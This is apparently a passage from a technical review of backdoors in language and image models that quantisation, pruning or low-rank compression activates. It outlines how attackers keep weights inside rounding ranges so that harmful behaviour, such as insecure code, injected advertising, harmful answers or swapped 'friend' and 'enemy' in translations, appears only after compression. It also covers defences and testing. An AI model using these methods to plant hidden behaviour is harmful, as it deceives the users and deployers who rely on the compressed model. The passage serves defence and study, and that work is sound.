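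In the comparison with DeCNIP, 4-bit quantisation only modestly weakened backdoors in language models. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports mixed results for models that process both images and text, where AI agents had planted the backdoors by editing the weights directly. In a content-moderation model edited by Claude Opus 5.5, the backdoor still worked every time at 8 and 4 bits. In other cases, quantisation removed the backdoor but ruined the model. One moderation model then labelled every input "Safe", and another produced malformed output.

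The unedited versions of these models still worked after quantisation, so a model that breaks when the public original does not deserves suspicion.

### Attacks that rounding activates

Quantisation can also set off an attack, because many different weights round to the same stored value. If the stored values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.75 and 0.85 becomes 0.8. An attacker can hide harmful behaviour by moving a weight from 0.83 to 0.76, but both values round to 0.8, so quantisation undoes the change and can bring the behaviour back.

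Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, first trained a model to behave harmfully and calculated the range of values that would leave each rounded weight unchanged. They then trained the full-precision model to behave well, keeping every weight inside its range:

new w = clip(w − ηg, L, U)

Here η is the learning rate, g is the slope of the training loss, and clip moves any value outside the range from L to U to the nearer end. The largest weight in each block must stay fixed because it sets the spacing of the stored values. An attacker who doesn't know which method the buyer will use can keep each weight inside the ranges for several methods at once.

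In *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), the same group extended the attack to GGUF, a file format used by the popular programs ollama and llama.cpp. Common GGUF variants choose the spacing by optimising over a whole block of weights, so the attacker cannot calculate exact ranges. The group found that it is usually enough to let each weight move only between its original value and its rounded one. A single model could carry the attack for nine GGUF variants.

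The table shows some of the strongest results from the two papers. Code counts as secure if an automatic checker found none of the security flaws being tested.

| Behaviour | Model | Original | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes secure code | StarCoder-3B | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% (8-bit) |
| Refuses harmless requests | Gemma-2B | 0.2% | 0.7% | 39.1% (4-bit) |
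| Mentions McDonald's | Gemma-2B | 0% | 0.1% | 74.7% (4-bit) |
| Answers harmful requests | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% (4-bit GGUF) |

The original models in this table ran at full precision, so the table does not show how quantisation affects a model that was not built to turn malicious. The effect is probably small by comparison, since *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a systematic study in which 4-bit quantisation largely preserved trustworthiness. The same paper presents an attack that needs only a small file of LoRA weights and does not require the attacker to know how the buyer will quantise the model. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops new training methods for quantisation attacks.

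### Adding noise or changing the quantiser

Adding a small amount of random noise to the weights before quantisation can stop the attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code from an attacked 8-bit version of Phi-2, a small language model, from 18.5% to 97.5%, and its score on programming problems from 43.6% to 47.8%. A standard deviation of 0.0001 raised the share of secure code to only 32.6%, and one of 0.01 cut the programming score to 13.8%.

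The noise probably works because it preserves the attacker's correction on average. In the example above, suppose the attacker has moved many weights to 0.76 and the buyer adds random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. About 60% of the weights round to 0.8 and 40% to 0.7, for an average of 0.76. Without noise, they would all round to 0.8.

The right amount of noise varies between models. For the GGUF attack, Egashira and colleagues found that a noise level of 0.001 worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but noticeably damaged Llama3.1-8B, for which 0.0001 was enough. They found these levels by measuring the attack, which a buyer can do only if she knows what behaviour to look for.

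Noise also works less well at low precision, at least in image classifiers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports that on MobileNetV2, adding noise cut the success rate of one 8-bit attack from 97% to 6% and left accuracy at 93%. With noise, the 4-bit version of the attack still succeeded 33% of the time, and accuracy fell from 93% to 70%. EFRAP, a defence that rounds some weights to the farther of the two neighbouring values, did better, with 5% attack success and 89% accuracy.

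The buyer could instead choose a method that the attacker did not expect. GPTQ, for example, rounds weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to offset each error, which makes the final values harder to predict. In *AGENTQ* (2026), an attack on AI agents worked 87% of the time with AWQ, a simpler method, but never with GPTQ. But this protection isn't dependable. When Egashira and colleagues aimed their own attack at GPTQ, the share of secure code fell from 96.0% to 42.6% after quantisation, although the advertising version of the attack barely worked.

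In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that makes translation models swap "friend" and "enemy" in military messages after 8-bit quantisation, and tested it with other quantisation methods. In Meta's NLLB model, the attack inverted 84% of these terms at 8 bits, 46% with a 4-bit format called NF4, and only 5% with two other 4-bit formats. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will carry over to another method.

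A second translator, M2M100, inverted 86% of the terms at 8 bits and 5% with NF4. But with NF4 it scored only 8.6 out of 100 on a general translation test, compared with 35.4 for NLLB, so the change of format may have broken the translator rather than protected it. All these results come from single runs on synthetic messages.

### Low-rank compression and the smallest harmful change

Low-rank compression replaces a matrix of weights with the product of two thinner matrices. A rank-k version keeps the k strongest patterns in the original matrix and discards the rest. Evans and Tanner showed that low-rank compression can also activate a backdoor (*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, 2026).

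The researchers trained the full and compressed versions of a model together. The full version learned to answer triggered inputs correctly, while the compressed version learned to give the attacker's answers. As a control, they trained ordinary backdoors that worked in both versions. The table shows attack success before and after compression, as well as accuracy for the backdoor that stays hidden until compression.

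| Model and compression | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden backdoor | Accuracy with hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10, final layer from rank 10 to 8 | 97.0% → 97.0% | 10.1% → 96.2% | 85.9% → 85.1% |
| Phi-2, rank 2,560 to 1,500 | 100% → 100% | 45.5% → 86.0% | 84.0% → 77.5% |
| Phi-2, 20% pruned | 100% → 100% | 32.0% → 99.3% | 90.0% → 64.5% |

Compression did not weaken the ordinary backdoors. Before compression, the hidden backdoor in VGG16 had almost no visible effect, since its success rate of about 10% is what chance would produce with ten classes. The hidden backdoors in Phi-2 were much less well concealed, because they already worked on a third or more of triggered questions.

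Evans and Tanner also worked out how far compression can change the weights before it could alter a prediction. Let γ be the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. Let ‖Δθ‖ be the overall size of the change to the weights, and S the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the weights. The prediction can change only if:

γ ≤ √2 × S × ‖Δθ‖

The formula was tested on one image and a ResNet18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. The margin was 2.55. With 10% of the weights pruned, the formula's right-hand side was 1.61, too small to change the prediction. At 11% the formula no longer ruled out a change, but the prediction did not change until 17%.

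A buyer could not use this to certify a model against an unknown trigger, because calculating the margin requires the triggered input. S was also estimated from slopes at the current weights, so the limit is not strictly guaranteed even for that one image.

The safe limits may also allow too little compression to be useful. For Phi-2, the lowest rank that should leave predictions on the tested examples unchanged was about 1,900 or 2,100, depending on the version of the calculation. A rank-k version of an m × n matrix stores k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. Phi-2's feed-forward matrices are 2,560 by 10,240, so rank 1,900 saves 7% of the space and rank 2,100 saves none.

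### What to test before and after compressing

The buyer should first test the model as delivered and run any backdoor detectors on it, since some detectors stop working after quantisation. Passing these tests does not show that the compressed version is safe. Dardini and colleagues prove that two models can behave differently at full precision but become identical after quantisation, so good behaviour at either precision does not guarantee good behaviour at the other.

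She should then repeat the tests on the exact file she plans to use, with the same software and settings. According to Dardini and colleagues, this would have exposed the harmful behaviour in every one of their experiments. The same applies if she downloads a model that someone else has already compressed, because the person who made a GGUF file may have compressed a malicious original in good faith.

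General benchmarks are not enough to detect this kind of attack. After 50% Wanda pruning, the attacked Qwen averaged 55.2% on these benchmarks, close to the original's 57.0%, even though it answered far more harmful requests. The buyer should also test the model on harmful requests, harmless requests it should answer, and the tasks where a mistake would do the most damage, such as writing secure code or translating the word "enemy". Comparing answers to the same prompts before and after compression may reveal behaviour she hadn't thought to test for, such as advertising.

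If a trusted model of the same design exists, the buyer can compress it in the same way as a control. Without one, she can still test the delivered model by lightly pruning a copy, even if she doesn't plan to use the pruned copy. In all five chat models that Egashira and colleagues tested, 20% pruning by magnitude or Wanda changed the original's rate of harmful answers by less than two percentage points but raised the attacked version's rate to at least 87%. An attacker who expected this test could try to hide the correction in weights that only heavier pruning deletes, so the buyer should also test the pruning rate she intends to use.

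These tests are unlikely to find a backdoor that needs both compression and a secret trigger, like those of Evans and Tanner. The compressed model would behave normally unless one of the buyer's prompts happened to contain the trigger.
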